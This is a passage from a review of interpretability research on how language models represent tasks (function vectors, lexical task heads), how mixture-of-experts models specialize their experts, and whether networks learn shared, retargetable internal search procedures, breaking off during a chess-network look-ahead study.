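Yin and Steinhardt then ablated increasing numbers of heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Because some heads score high on both measures, the researchers excluded the top function-vector heads when ablating induction heads, and vice versa. Ablating function-vector heads clearly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples, most of all in the larger models. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Earlier studies may have attributed effects to induction heads that came from heads scoring high on both measures.

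This experiment is better evidence of reuse than the success of the vectors. Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads using only 26 of the tasks, then measured the damage on the other 11 and on 8 new ones. The heads therefore matter for tasks not used to select them, although four of the new tasks are variants of existing ones.

Li and Subramani's results show that such heads might simply be useful for all text. Yin and Steinhardt measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th, which reflects how well it uses context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced this improvement more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the difference between the two effects shrank in larger models. Function-vector heads thus seem to matter more for learning tasks from examples than for using context in general.

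Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven of the models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had first been strong induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. They suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they haven't tested this by preventing induction heads from forming.

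### Examples and instructions

A model can also learn what to do from an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". If it had a single representation of the task, examples and instructions should both produce it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this on about 50 tasks, mainly with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters.

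They adapted the method of Todd and colleagues to instructions. An instruction has no equivalent of a shuffled list of examples, so they replaced the instruction with three kinds of uninformative text: random text generated by the model, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on questions without instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50%.

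The heads were mostly different from those selected with examples. Each set had 20 heads, and the two sets shared 7 in the 3-billion-parameter models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter models (Jaccard overlaps of 0.21 and 0.11). Random sets of this size would share less than one head on average, so the overlap is small but above chance. The same task can therefore have at least two working vectors, built mostly from different heads.

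Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they contain different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector in a similar direction.

Davidson and colleagues also built vectors using heads selected with one kind of prompt and activations from the other. Heads selected with instructions worked better with activations from examples than heads selected with examples did with activations from instructions. The researchers conclude that models use partly overlapping mechanisms for instructions and examples, but note that they can't rule out a common representation that their method misses.

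### Heads that output words about the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found more sharing when they selected heads differently. They converted each head's output directly into scores for words and looked for heads whose top words describe the task, which they call lexical task heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head produces "cities" and "towns" for a prompt about capital cities, and another produces "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms.

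A head counts as a lexical task head for a style of prompt if, in at least 10% of the prompts, at least one of its top ten words is on a list of words about the task. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Similar tasks shared many heads, and unrelated tasks often used different ones.

The outputs again depend on the task. The head that produces "cities" when the task is to name capital cities produces "companies" when the task is to name the maker of a product. The head might identify the kind of answer required, in which case it would do the same work across different tasks.

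To test whether these heads affect the answer, Yang and colleagues copied their average activations into prompts containing only a word, such as "Japan:", and scaled them up. Activations from instructions and from examples had similar effects. Activations from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect on the capital-city task, even though the two tasks may share some heads. Across the 17 tasks, the intervention recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, so these heads account for only a small part of performance on some tasks.

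Lexical task heads were also more active when the model answered correctly than when it failed. In prompts that match products with their makers, one misleading example, "Hwasong-6: North Korea", could also be read as "name the country". It weakened the heads for naming makers and strengthened those for naming countries.

The results of Davidson and colleagues and Yang and colleagues are compatible because the two groups select heads differently. Davidson and colleagues pick the heads whose average outputs most improve the answer, while Yang and colleagues pick heads that produce recognisable words. Yang and colleagues' method depends on a hand-written list of words, though they got comparable heads with lists written by language models. A model could use separate heads to work out the task from examples and from instructions, and then use some of the same heads to represent the task in both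 cases.

### Tasks on which the vectors fail

Most tasks in this research involve turning one word into another. Hendel and colleagues used only single-token answers and acknowledged that more complex tasks may need more than one vector. The evidence on harder tasks is mixed.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, studied sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negation word ("not"), and another was to identify its scope, the words it applies to ("call customer service often"). They counted only sentences that GPT-J or Qwen3-4B handled correctly with ten examples. Vectors for finding the negation word reached 80% to 90% accuracy, but those for identifying its scope reached 0% to 50%. Answer length is unlikely to be the only reason for the low scope accuracy, since GPT-J also did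 badly when it had to give just the last word of the scope.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested function vectors for 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activation with examples and without them. Accuracy was high for past tenses (82% to 98%) and plurals (85% to 100%), but low for spelling words backwards (3% to 39%). Accuracy at naming a word's category was 90% in one model and 9% in another. These are the best results across many layers and steering strengths, so they are probably optimistic.

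Vectors worked best on tasks that the model could already partly do without examples (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across tasks). Nadaf concludes that they redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones. This fits the view that a vector selects a task and other parts of the model carry it out.

Nadaf also converted the vectors into words and found no coherent pattern in them, even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. A model can therefore represent a task in a form that doesn't correspond to words, which a search for lexical task heads would miss.

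Showing that a vector produces a behaviour also does not prove that the model uses that vector. Nadaf cites earlier work that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors, all producing the same behaviour. This concern applies less to function vectors, which come from the model's own activations on the task, than to vectors that researchers optimize to have an effect.

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, tested function vectors on numerical tasks, in which a small transformer sees input-output pairs from an unknown function and predicts the next output. They made the prompts longer than any in training, which disrupts the model's predictions, and found that function vectors did not restore them. This result is hard to interpret because the examples are still correct and the problem is the prompt's length, so a vector might encode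 the function perfectly and still not restore the predictions.

Saglam and colleagues had more success summing over all the heads in each layer, with weights they trained for the purpose. This sum may capture contributions that a short list of heads misses. But as with learned masks, training the weights might create a useful vector that the original model never forms.

### Heads that work against the answer

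A sum over heads can also hide heads that have opposing effects. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on tasks with a hidden rule. One rule labels a pair of numbers A if their sum is above 7 and B otherwise. The prompt gives four labelled pairs, and the model must label a fifth.

Wang selected heads that respond to the labels in the examples, then measured whether each one pushed the model towards the right label or away from it. Across three models and two families of rules, 54 heads helped and 27 hindered (counting a head twice if it appeared in both families). Ablating the hindering heads raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, ablating the helpful heads lowered the average preference for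 the right label by 0.25, and ablating the hindering heads raised it by 0.29. Ablating both groups together left it unchanged, so someone who ablated only the whole set could have concluded that these heads don't matter.

The models could barely do these tasks. In the case with the largest gain, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4%, and guessing between two labels would give about 50%. Wang also selected heads differently from Todd and colleagues, who kept the heads that raised the probability of the right answer most on average. Their method would tend to leave out heads that usually lower that probability.

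The heads' roles changed between tasks. In the smallest model, one group of heads helped with antonyms but hindered the model on capital cities and one of the rule tasks. Two tasks can therefore share heads that push the model towards the right answer in one and away from it in the other.

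## What experts specialize in, in mixture-of-experts models

To find a circuit or a function vector, researchers have to work out which parts of a model matter for a task. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, some of this information is easy to record. The model replaces the MLP block in each layer with many smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so anyone who runs the model can see which experts process which text. Most of the evidence points to a messier division of work than one expert for biology and another for law.

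### How the router chooses

A token reaches an MoE layer as a hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents it at that point. The router is a matrix P with one row per expert. Multiplying P by h gives each expert a score, or logit:

g = P h

The layer picks the k experts with the highest logits. A softmax turns the logits into positive weights s, which add up to 1 across all experts. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts produce:

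output = Σ s_e × expert_e(h), summed over the k chosen experts

OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters, sends each token to 8 of the 64 experts in a layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128, gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32 and Mixtral uses 2 of 8.

Suppose a layer has three experts and k is 2. Expert 1's logit is the first number in h, expert 2's is the second number, and expert 3's is the first number with its sign reversed. The third number in h does not affect the routing.

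| Token | h | Logits of experts 1, 2, 3 | Experts chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0) | 2, 1, −2 | 1 and 2 |
| B | (2.1, 0.9, 0.2) | 2.1, 0.9, −2.1 | 1 and 2 |
| C | (2, 1, 9) | 2, 1, −2 | 1 and 2 |
| D | (−2, 1, 0) | −2, 1, 2 | 3 and 2 |

For token A, the output is 0.72 times expert 1's output plus 0.27 times expert 2's. (Some models rescale these weights to add up to 1.) A and B are similar and go to the same experts. C is further from A than D is, yet C goes to the same experts as A because it differs from A only in a direction that doesn't affect routing.

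Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove the general version of the first observation. The simplest form of their bound is

‖P h₁ − P h₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that the router can stretch any vector. If two hidden states are close, their logits must be close too. They also derive a tighter bound that concentrates on the directions in which the tokens actually vary. In five models, pairs of tokens with similar hidden states did have similar logits, while pairs with different hidden states sometimes had similar logits and sometimes didn't. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but tokens A and C show that they are not necessary.

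The bound also applies to logits, not to the final choice of expert. If k is 1, a token with logits 1.01 and 1 goes to the first expert and a token with logits 1 and 1.01 goes to the second, even though their logits are nearly identical. Still, what experts specialize in depends largely on how the rest of the model represents text, because those representations are the router's only input.

### Load balancing

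Without intervention, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Developers often counter this with a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty for uneven use. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick analyse a simplified version:

loss = ‖average of softmax(P h) over all tokens − 1/E‖²

Here E is the number of experts, and 1/E is each expert's equal share of the weight. If three experts receive average weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 0.367² + 0.133² + 0.233² = 0.21. If each receives a third, the loss is 0.

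This load-balancing loss affects which differences between tokens the router can use. Suppose the third number in h were 9 for every token, and expert 1's logit included it. Expert 1's logit would then rise by 9 on every token, and the router would always choose it. The loss pushes the router to give every expert the same weight on whatever all tokens have in common, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change which experts are chosen. The proof assumes small logits, but the prediction fits gpt-oss-20b, where hidden states become more alike in deeper layers and the router suppresses their shared direction. Two models trained without a load-balancing loss did not show this pattern.

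Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite an earlier finding that models lose their specialization when developers balance the load across experts within small batches of text. A small batch may contain only a few subjects, so an even split forces tokens on the same subject to go to many experts.

### Subjects, words and contexts

The simplest way to study specialization is to run different kinds of text through a model and count how often each expert is active. According to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, the OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 teams did this and found that texts from different domains activate markedly different sets of experts. But the Mixtral team saw no obvious pattern by topic, and the OpenMoE team concluded that routing depends mostly on the token itself, regardless of context.

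Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that Mixtral's experts lack specialization because of sparse upcycling, in which developers build the experts from an existing dense model (one without experts), and that the OpenMoE result comes from insufficient training. Neither explanation has been tested directly. They tested the role of context in gpt-oss-20b by placing the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about code. The two occurrences used largely the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap fell in later layers. So one model can route by token at some depths and by context at others.

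Counts like these are averages over many texts, and they can differ between domains even if no expert is dedicated to one. An expert that handles 3% of biology tokens and 1% of legal tokens would look like a biology specialist, but it might mainly handle something else, such as plural endings, that was more common in the biology texts.

### A committee for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts used in every domain. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains such as mathematics, law and business, and biomedicine. They recorded the router's weights at the last token for each question, then averaged them within each domain.

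The top eight experts in one domain were mostly the top eight in the others. In OLMoE, the average Jaccard overlap between domains was 0.87. Two sets of eight that share seven experts have an overlap of 0.78, so most pairs of domains differed by at most one expert. From the experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80% of domains, the researchers selected those whose rank best combined a high average with stability across domains. They call this group the standing committee. The table gives its size and its share of the total routing weight in three layers of each model.

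| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 experts, 66.3% | 3 experts, 60.7% | 4 experts, 70.5% |
| OLMoE | 3 experts, 43.9% | 2 experts, 29.7% | 3 experts, 44.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 experts, 54.0% | 5 experts, 67.0% | 3 experts, 50.9% |

In the late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each committee member receives about 36 times as much weight as the average expert outside the committee. The model's designers also included two "shared" experts that process every token, to free the other experts to specialize.

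The result depends heavily on which token position the researchers examined. After the last token of a multiple-choice question, the model must produce an answer, whatever the subject. The hidden state at that token is therefore likely to be similar across subjects, and similar hidden states are routed to similar experts. This could also explain how a committee persists despite load balancing, which evens out expert use over all tokens. A few experts could process most of the final tokens of exam questions and still process an ordinary share of tokens overall.

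In a case study of individual tokens, words such as "which", "what", "the" and "in" repeatedly activated the same committee members across domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee handles reasoning and syntax, but a word like "which" occurs in most exam questions whether or not they require much reasoning. Committee membership also depends on the choice of k. When the researchers repeated the OLMoE analysis with k set to 6 instead of 8, only 39% of the original members remained.

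### Probing the neurons inside an expert

Routing records show which tokens an expert receives, but not what it does with them. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, examined the neurons inside experts with a method called k-sparse probing, where k is a number of neurons. They tested 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of LaTeX (a typesetting language) and computer code, in 12 models, some with experts and some dense:

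1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which have the concept.
2. Record the activation of every neuron in a block. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sent to it.
3. Score each neuron by the difference between its average activation on tokens with the concept and on tokens without it, ignoring the sign.
4. Keep the k neurons with the highest scores and train a simple classifier to detect the concept from those neurons alone.
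5. Test the classifier on tokens held back from training.

A neuron's score is the difference between its average activation on tokens with the concept and on other tokens. For example, a neuron that averages 3 on LaTeX tokens and 0.2 on others scores 2.8. Herbst and colleagues repeated this for every layer and every expert, with classifiers that used between 1 and 64 neurons, and reported the best result for each concept. The number of neurons the classifier needs indicates how spread out a concept is, from dozens of neurons down to one, in which case the concept has something close to its own neuron.

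In the MoE models, a single neuron was often nearly enough. The dense models did much worse with one neuron but caught up as the number of neurons, k, increased. The effect was strongest in models that use a small fraction of their experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B (6%), and weaker in Mixtral (25%). OLMoE also beat a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token.

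The comparison favours the MoE models in two ways. They have far more blocks to search, since OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers and a dense model has one block per layer. Each classifier also saw only the tokens sent to its expert, so the router had already separated out some of the text, as Herbst and colleagues acknowledge. A neuron that can pick out LaTeX among those tokens might do badly on text in general. Probing also shows only that a neuron carries information about a concept, not that the model uses it.

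### Closing brackets and other narrow jobs

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. They searched a large collection of text for the passages where an expert adds most to the residual stream, measured by its routing weight times the size of its output. A language model received the 20 strongest passages and the words the expert's output makes more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. Another language model used the label to judge which of 20 new passages activate the expert. They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B.

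The labels describe functions much narrower than a subject. One expert in a late layer of OLMoE is active inside LaTeX formatting and promotes closing brackets. Another continues abbreviations from role-playing games, and one in an early layer helps complete chemical names after endings such as "-amine". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts carry out specific operations, often within one domain, rather than specializing in whole subjects or processing particular tokens.

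To test the labels, they chose 30 experts in OLMoE and had a language model write 20 prompts for each, based only on its label. Each prompt contains a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the target word in its layer or among the top eight. But OLMoE activates only eight experts per token, so any active expert that raises the target's score at all is in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the expert was inactive 80% of the time, close to the 87.5% expected for an expert picked at random. The labels therefore predict when experts are active. The test is weaker evidence about what they contribute, because it estimates each expert's share of the output without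 removing any experts.

To measure specialization without labels, Herbst and colleagues grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and calculated how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow jobs rather than broad subjects. However, splitting a category into smaller ones can never lower this kind of score, so some of the increase would be expected whatever the experts do.

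### One expert with many unrelated uses

A label based on an expert's 20 strongest passages may describe only its most prominent use. To find other uses, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, used sparse autoencoders to break activations into features and found the 20 features that best predict whether a token goes to a given expert. They described each feature in words, grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters, and counted how many clusters each expert's features covered.

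An expert that specialized in one subject would score 1. The average score was 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. Assigning 20 features to 50 clusters at random would give an expected score of 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6. The experts are therefore more coherent than chance but far from specialized in a single subject. One expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices, and another responded to medical conditions and electronic components.

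The figure of about 11 depends on the choice of 20 features and 50 clusters. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert. This may make the experts look more mixed than they are, because two experts that handle the same subject have to split its features between them.

There are two proposed reasons why a model might use the same expert for unrelated topics. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without much interference, just as features that are rarely active together can share neurons. Second, if load balancing spreads each topic over many experts, each expert will end up with pieces of many topics. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet.

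Lasy and colleagues also wrote descriptions of experts based on their features and tested how well a language model could predict routing from those descriptions. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted activations that are real (precision) with the share of real activations that were predicted (recall).

| Basis for predicting when an expert is active | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
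|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description based on features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Herbst and colleagues reported F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts, but half of the passages in their test were positive, so predicting "active" every time would score 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). In the test used by Lasy and colleagues, 15% of the passages were positive, and predicting "active" every time would score only 0.26. Even their best descriptions miss much of what determines the routing.

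These findings can both be right. Each neuron in an expert might respond to one concept, as the probes suggest, while different neurons in the same expert respond to unrelated concepts. The expert would then have many narrow functions. This would also explain how a domain can depend on particular experts that aren't dedicated to it. Lasy and colleagues cite evidence that developers can remove half of a model's experts and keep most of its ability to write code. The remaining experts contribute to coding but may also do many other things.

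### The same problem, different experts

If experts carry out the operations a problem requires, two solutions to the same problem should use similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this with solutions that 60 language models wrote to 30 questions from a mathematics competition. They ran the solutions through three MoE models and, for each solution, identified the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of all expert use.

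Solutions to the same question by two different models overlapped by about 60% on average. Solutions to different questions by the same model overlapped about as much, and two solutions to the same question by the same model clearly overlapped more. Which model wrote the solution therefore affected the routing about as much as which problem it solved, perhaps because each model has its own style and way of laying out an argument.

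It is hard to say whether 60% is high. If a model used all its experts equally, it would take 80% of them to cover 80% of the use, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.8/1.2 = 67%. The comparison between conditions is more informative than the 60% itself. That comparison covers only competition mathematics, so it doesn't show whether mathematics and law use different experts.

Routing can also change once a model starts to write. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia article about Wimbledon activated almost the same experts while the model read them. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on such texts but substantially on text that included the model's answers. They suspect that late layers reflect what the model is about to write,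 and gpt-oss-20b begins all its answers in much the same way. Experts recorded at the end of a prompt, as in the committee study, may therefore differ from those the model uses to work out an answer.

### Removing experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends on its expert committees by stopping the router from choosing them, one layer at a time. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% without an early committee, to 9% without a middle one and to 3% without a late one. The share of questions with no usable answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%.

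This shows that the committees matter, but not that they have a special role in reasoning. A model that had lost only its knowledge would still guess about a quarter of the answers correctly, so 3% accuracy suggests that removing the committees damaged the model's output more generally. The researchers did not remove any other experts for comparison, and they acknowledge that they lack controls using random experts or experts used equally often.

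Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, used better controls to look for experts needed for individual facts. A model may answer a question correctly in some languages but not in others, so for each question they looked for experts that received more weight in the languages where the model was right. They excluded the first and last few layers and experts that ranked near the top for many questions, and corrected for how much the model generally uses each expert in each language.

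This left an average of 20 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, out of about 6,000 in each model. They then deactivated these experts and asked the question again. The table gives the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Experts deactivated | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for this question | 48.0 | 35.5 |
| Those found for another question | 7.3 | 7.4 |
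| The same number at random | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The second row does the same job as the specificity test for circuits. The difference here is large, unlike for most of Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLP blocks. It probably helps that experts are smaller than whole MLP blocks, but Bandarkar and colleagues also excluded the most widely used experts in advance. Their result shows that a model has specific experts as well as general ones, but not that most experts are specific.

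The result is also consistent with each expert having many unrelated uses. Each of the 20 experts could help with hundreds of other facts, and another question would still be unlikely to depend on the same combination. The method only works for facts that the model knows unreliably, and removing experts did less damage when the model had been right in more than 80% of languages. Bandarkar and colleagues also note that these experts may help retrieve a fact without storing it.

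### Making specialization an objective

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text, and load balancing rewards it for using all its experts, but neither requires an expert's role to make sense to people. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) compared specialization that a network learns with specialization that researchers impose. Their small network compresses sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils, and an expert then reconstructs each one.

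Besides a load-balancing loss, they penalized the entropy of the routing weights for each sketch:

H = −Σ p_e log p_e

Two experts with weights of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, and weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Together, the penalties push the network to give one expert most of the weight for each sketch while using all experts equally over the whole dataset. In another version, the researchers trained the router to send each category to its own expert.

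The network that learned its own division had a lower reconstruction error than the one divided by human categories, about 15.7 against 16.6. Its best result used seven experts and the other network had only five, but learned routing also did better with most other numbers of experts. The learned division still largely followed the categories (a correlation of 0.80). The division that suits the task thus seems to be similar to the human one but not identical, at least for small sketches.

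Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, changed the design of a small language model to make its experts' specialization easier to identify. Each of the 8,192 experts responds to one direction in the hidden state and writes one direction back. Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the words each expert promotes and judged about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists, for example in European capitals or number words. About 65% were moderately mixed, even though the design leaves each expert little room for several functions.

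Blocking one expert for words about time reduced the probability of such words by 34%, and blocking one for places reduced the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking the experts for number words and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, apparently because the test prompts rarely used them. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but this is a weak control because each token uses only about a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert would seldom have been active.

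Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick mention expert divergence learning, a method for large language models that explicitly trains experts to differ from one another. They argue that without such an objective, we have no reason to expect experts to follow human categories.

### What shared experts say about reuse

An expert that a model uses in every subject might be task-general, for example by processing question words. Or the model might break without it for another reason, such as later layers depending on its output having a certain size. The committee experiments are compatible with both explanations. Telling them apart would require removing equally active experts outside the committee. It would also require checking whether the committee's experts use the same neurons in mathematics as in law, since an expert with many unrelated uses can be as coarse a unit as a whole MLP block.

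Experts that receive similar inputs can still contribute differently to a model's predictions. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, summarized the hidden states each expert receives by their 128 main directions. In six models, the directions for different experts were about as far apart as those for different regions of a single expert's inputs. Yet adding the lower-ranked experts chosen for a token improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

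Conversely, two tasks that use different experts may still involve the same computation, if the model has learned it more than once. Bandarkar and colleagues found signs of this when they deactivated the experts used for a question. GLM-4.5-Air then answered correctly in 3.9% of the cases where it had previously been wrong, while about 2% of answers change from one run to the next anyway. They infer that the model sometimes reaches an answer by another route when its usual one is blocked. If so, some facts that survive the removal of their experts may depend on those experts but have a backup elsewhere. Load balancing might encourage such copies, since an expert that performed a common operation alone would receive more than its share of tokens.

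## What the findings show about shared internal search

The main reason to expect one search procedure to serve many goals is that it would be more economical than a separate procedure for each. johnswentworth (2022) makes a version of this argument in *What's General-Purpose Search*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. A route-finding program that accepts any start and destination is a narrow example. Such a process is retargetable, meaning that it can pursue a new goal without changing how it works. The post lists retargeting as a possible strategy for AI alignment, since researchers who found such a process in a network might be able to give it a different goal.

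### The description-length argument

A program's description length is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to write it down. Suppose a network pursues ten goals, and that it takes 5,000 bits to describe a search procedure and another 200 to describe each goal.

One shared copy: 5,000 + 10 × 200 = 7,000 bits

Ten separate copies: 10 × (5,000 + 200) = 52,000 bits

If training favours short descriptions, it should arrive at the shared copy. A post by johnswentworth explains why it might. The fewer parameters a solution needs, the more of them are free to take any value, so compact solutions fill a larger part of the space of possible weights and training is more likely to find one. The post takes the core of this argument from a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which argued that a network can store a complicated policy compactly by storing only a way to search for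 it.

Search also tends to be recursive. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program may first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A search procedure that accepts new goals can solve its own subproblems, so it could be useful even in a network with a single final goal.

### Three premises

The first premise is that training favours short descriptions. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov objects that it favours small weights instead, because developers usually penalize the squares of the weights. Smaller weights don't always give a shorter description. If four neurons carry the same signal, a later neuron can read one of them with a weight of 1 or all four with weights of 0.25. The total penalty is 1 with one connection but only 0.25 with four. Vendrov also argues that if most parameters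 were free to vary, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but he puts the practical limit at about two.

Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had tentative mathematical evidence that the two preferences are roughly equivalent. He said solutions with fewer and smaller independent features occupy broader regions of weight space. He added that the free directions in that space need not line up with individual weights that could be deleted, which would explain why models are hard to shrink.

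The argument also assumes that connecting the shared part costs less than it saves. If each of n goals needs c extra bits of wiring to use a shared procedure of K bits, sharing is shorter when

n × c < (n − 1) × K

If a search procedure takes 5,000 bits and serves ten goals, sharing one copy saves space as long as the wiring takes less than 4,500 bits per goal. The networks trained on double addition learned two adders when one would have been enough. This is weaker evidence against shared search than it seems, because an adder is small, and routing numbers to a shared one may take about as many bits as a second adder. A search procedure is presumably much larger, so sharing it could save more.

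Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so a transformer that runs a search in layer 10 and searches a subproblem in layer 20 must store the search procedure twice. Vendrov therefore thinks that recursion favours general search only in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. A language model does reuse all its weights for each new token, but only after it has finished the previous one.

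Finally, the argument assumes that the network solves these tasks by search rather than by rules of thumb. If a set of rules for one goal takes 600 bits, ten sets take 6,000, less than the 7,000 for shared search, and search is shorter only with thirteen or more goals. The argument therefore depends on how varied the training goals are. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, points out that agents in the real world often face situations they could not have memorized, which creates direct pressure towards general methods.

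Rules of thumb can also be shared between goals because, according to johnswentworth, they tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time does well to look for an open slot first, whether they are planning a shopping trip or a workout. A network could therefore share much of its machinery between goals without containing a shared search procedure.

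Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because two programs can share a lot of information without sharing a separable part.

### What a demonstration needs

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a plan, which is only a sequence of future actions, from a search, which chooses among several complete or partial plans. A network can represent a plan without having compared it with any other, so finding a plan inside a network does not show that the network searches.

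The definition in johnswentworth's post is looser, because it covers only inputs and outputs. Oliver Sourbut notes in a comment that it would seem to include inverting a matrix to fit a line to data, which solves a whole class of problems without comparing any alternatives. The definition is loose because people rarely list whole plans and discard the bad ones. They rule out large classes of plans at once, for instance by checking the calendar before choosing a shop. *Searching for Search* adds that there seem to be many more search algorithms than the usual examples suggest. A fair test for search should accept partial plans and unusual algorithms, but it should still require that the network compare alternatives.

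A demonstration of shared internal search then needs four things:

1. **Location.** Researchers identify the parts that generate candidates, evaluate them and select one. Otherwise the network may be recalling an answer.
2. **Reuse.** The same parts do this work when the goal changes. Otherwise each goal may have its own search procedure.
3. **Retargeting.** When researchers replace only the representation of the goal, the behaviour follows the new goal. This shows that the procedure takes the goal as an input. Two tasks could use the same heads and still have their goals built into the weights.
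4. **Specificity.** Ablating the parts does much less damage to tasks that need no search. Without this control, the parts might be ones that every task needs, as Li and Subramani's specificity gap showed for many components.

How different the goals are also matters. Moving the destination on a map changes the goal only in a weak sense, and most route-finders can handle it. The claim about general systems is about goals as different as winning a game and arranging a meeting.

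### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a conventional tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the tree search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), so it had to choose a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 attention heads that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Its developers trained it to match the results of tree searches by an earlier model, so training rewarded any look-ahead it could do internally.

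Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version of it does not, because simple rules are least likely to be enough to solve these. Each puzzle has a known best line of at least three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly in a way that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square and layer at a time.

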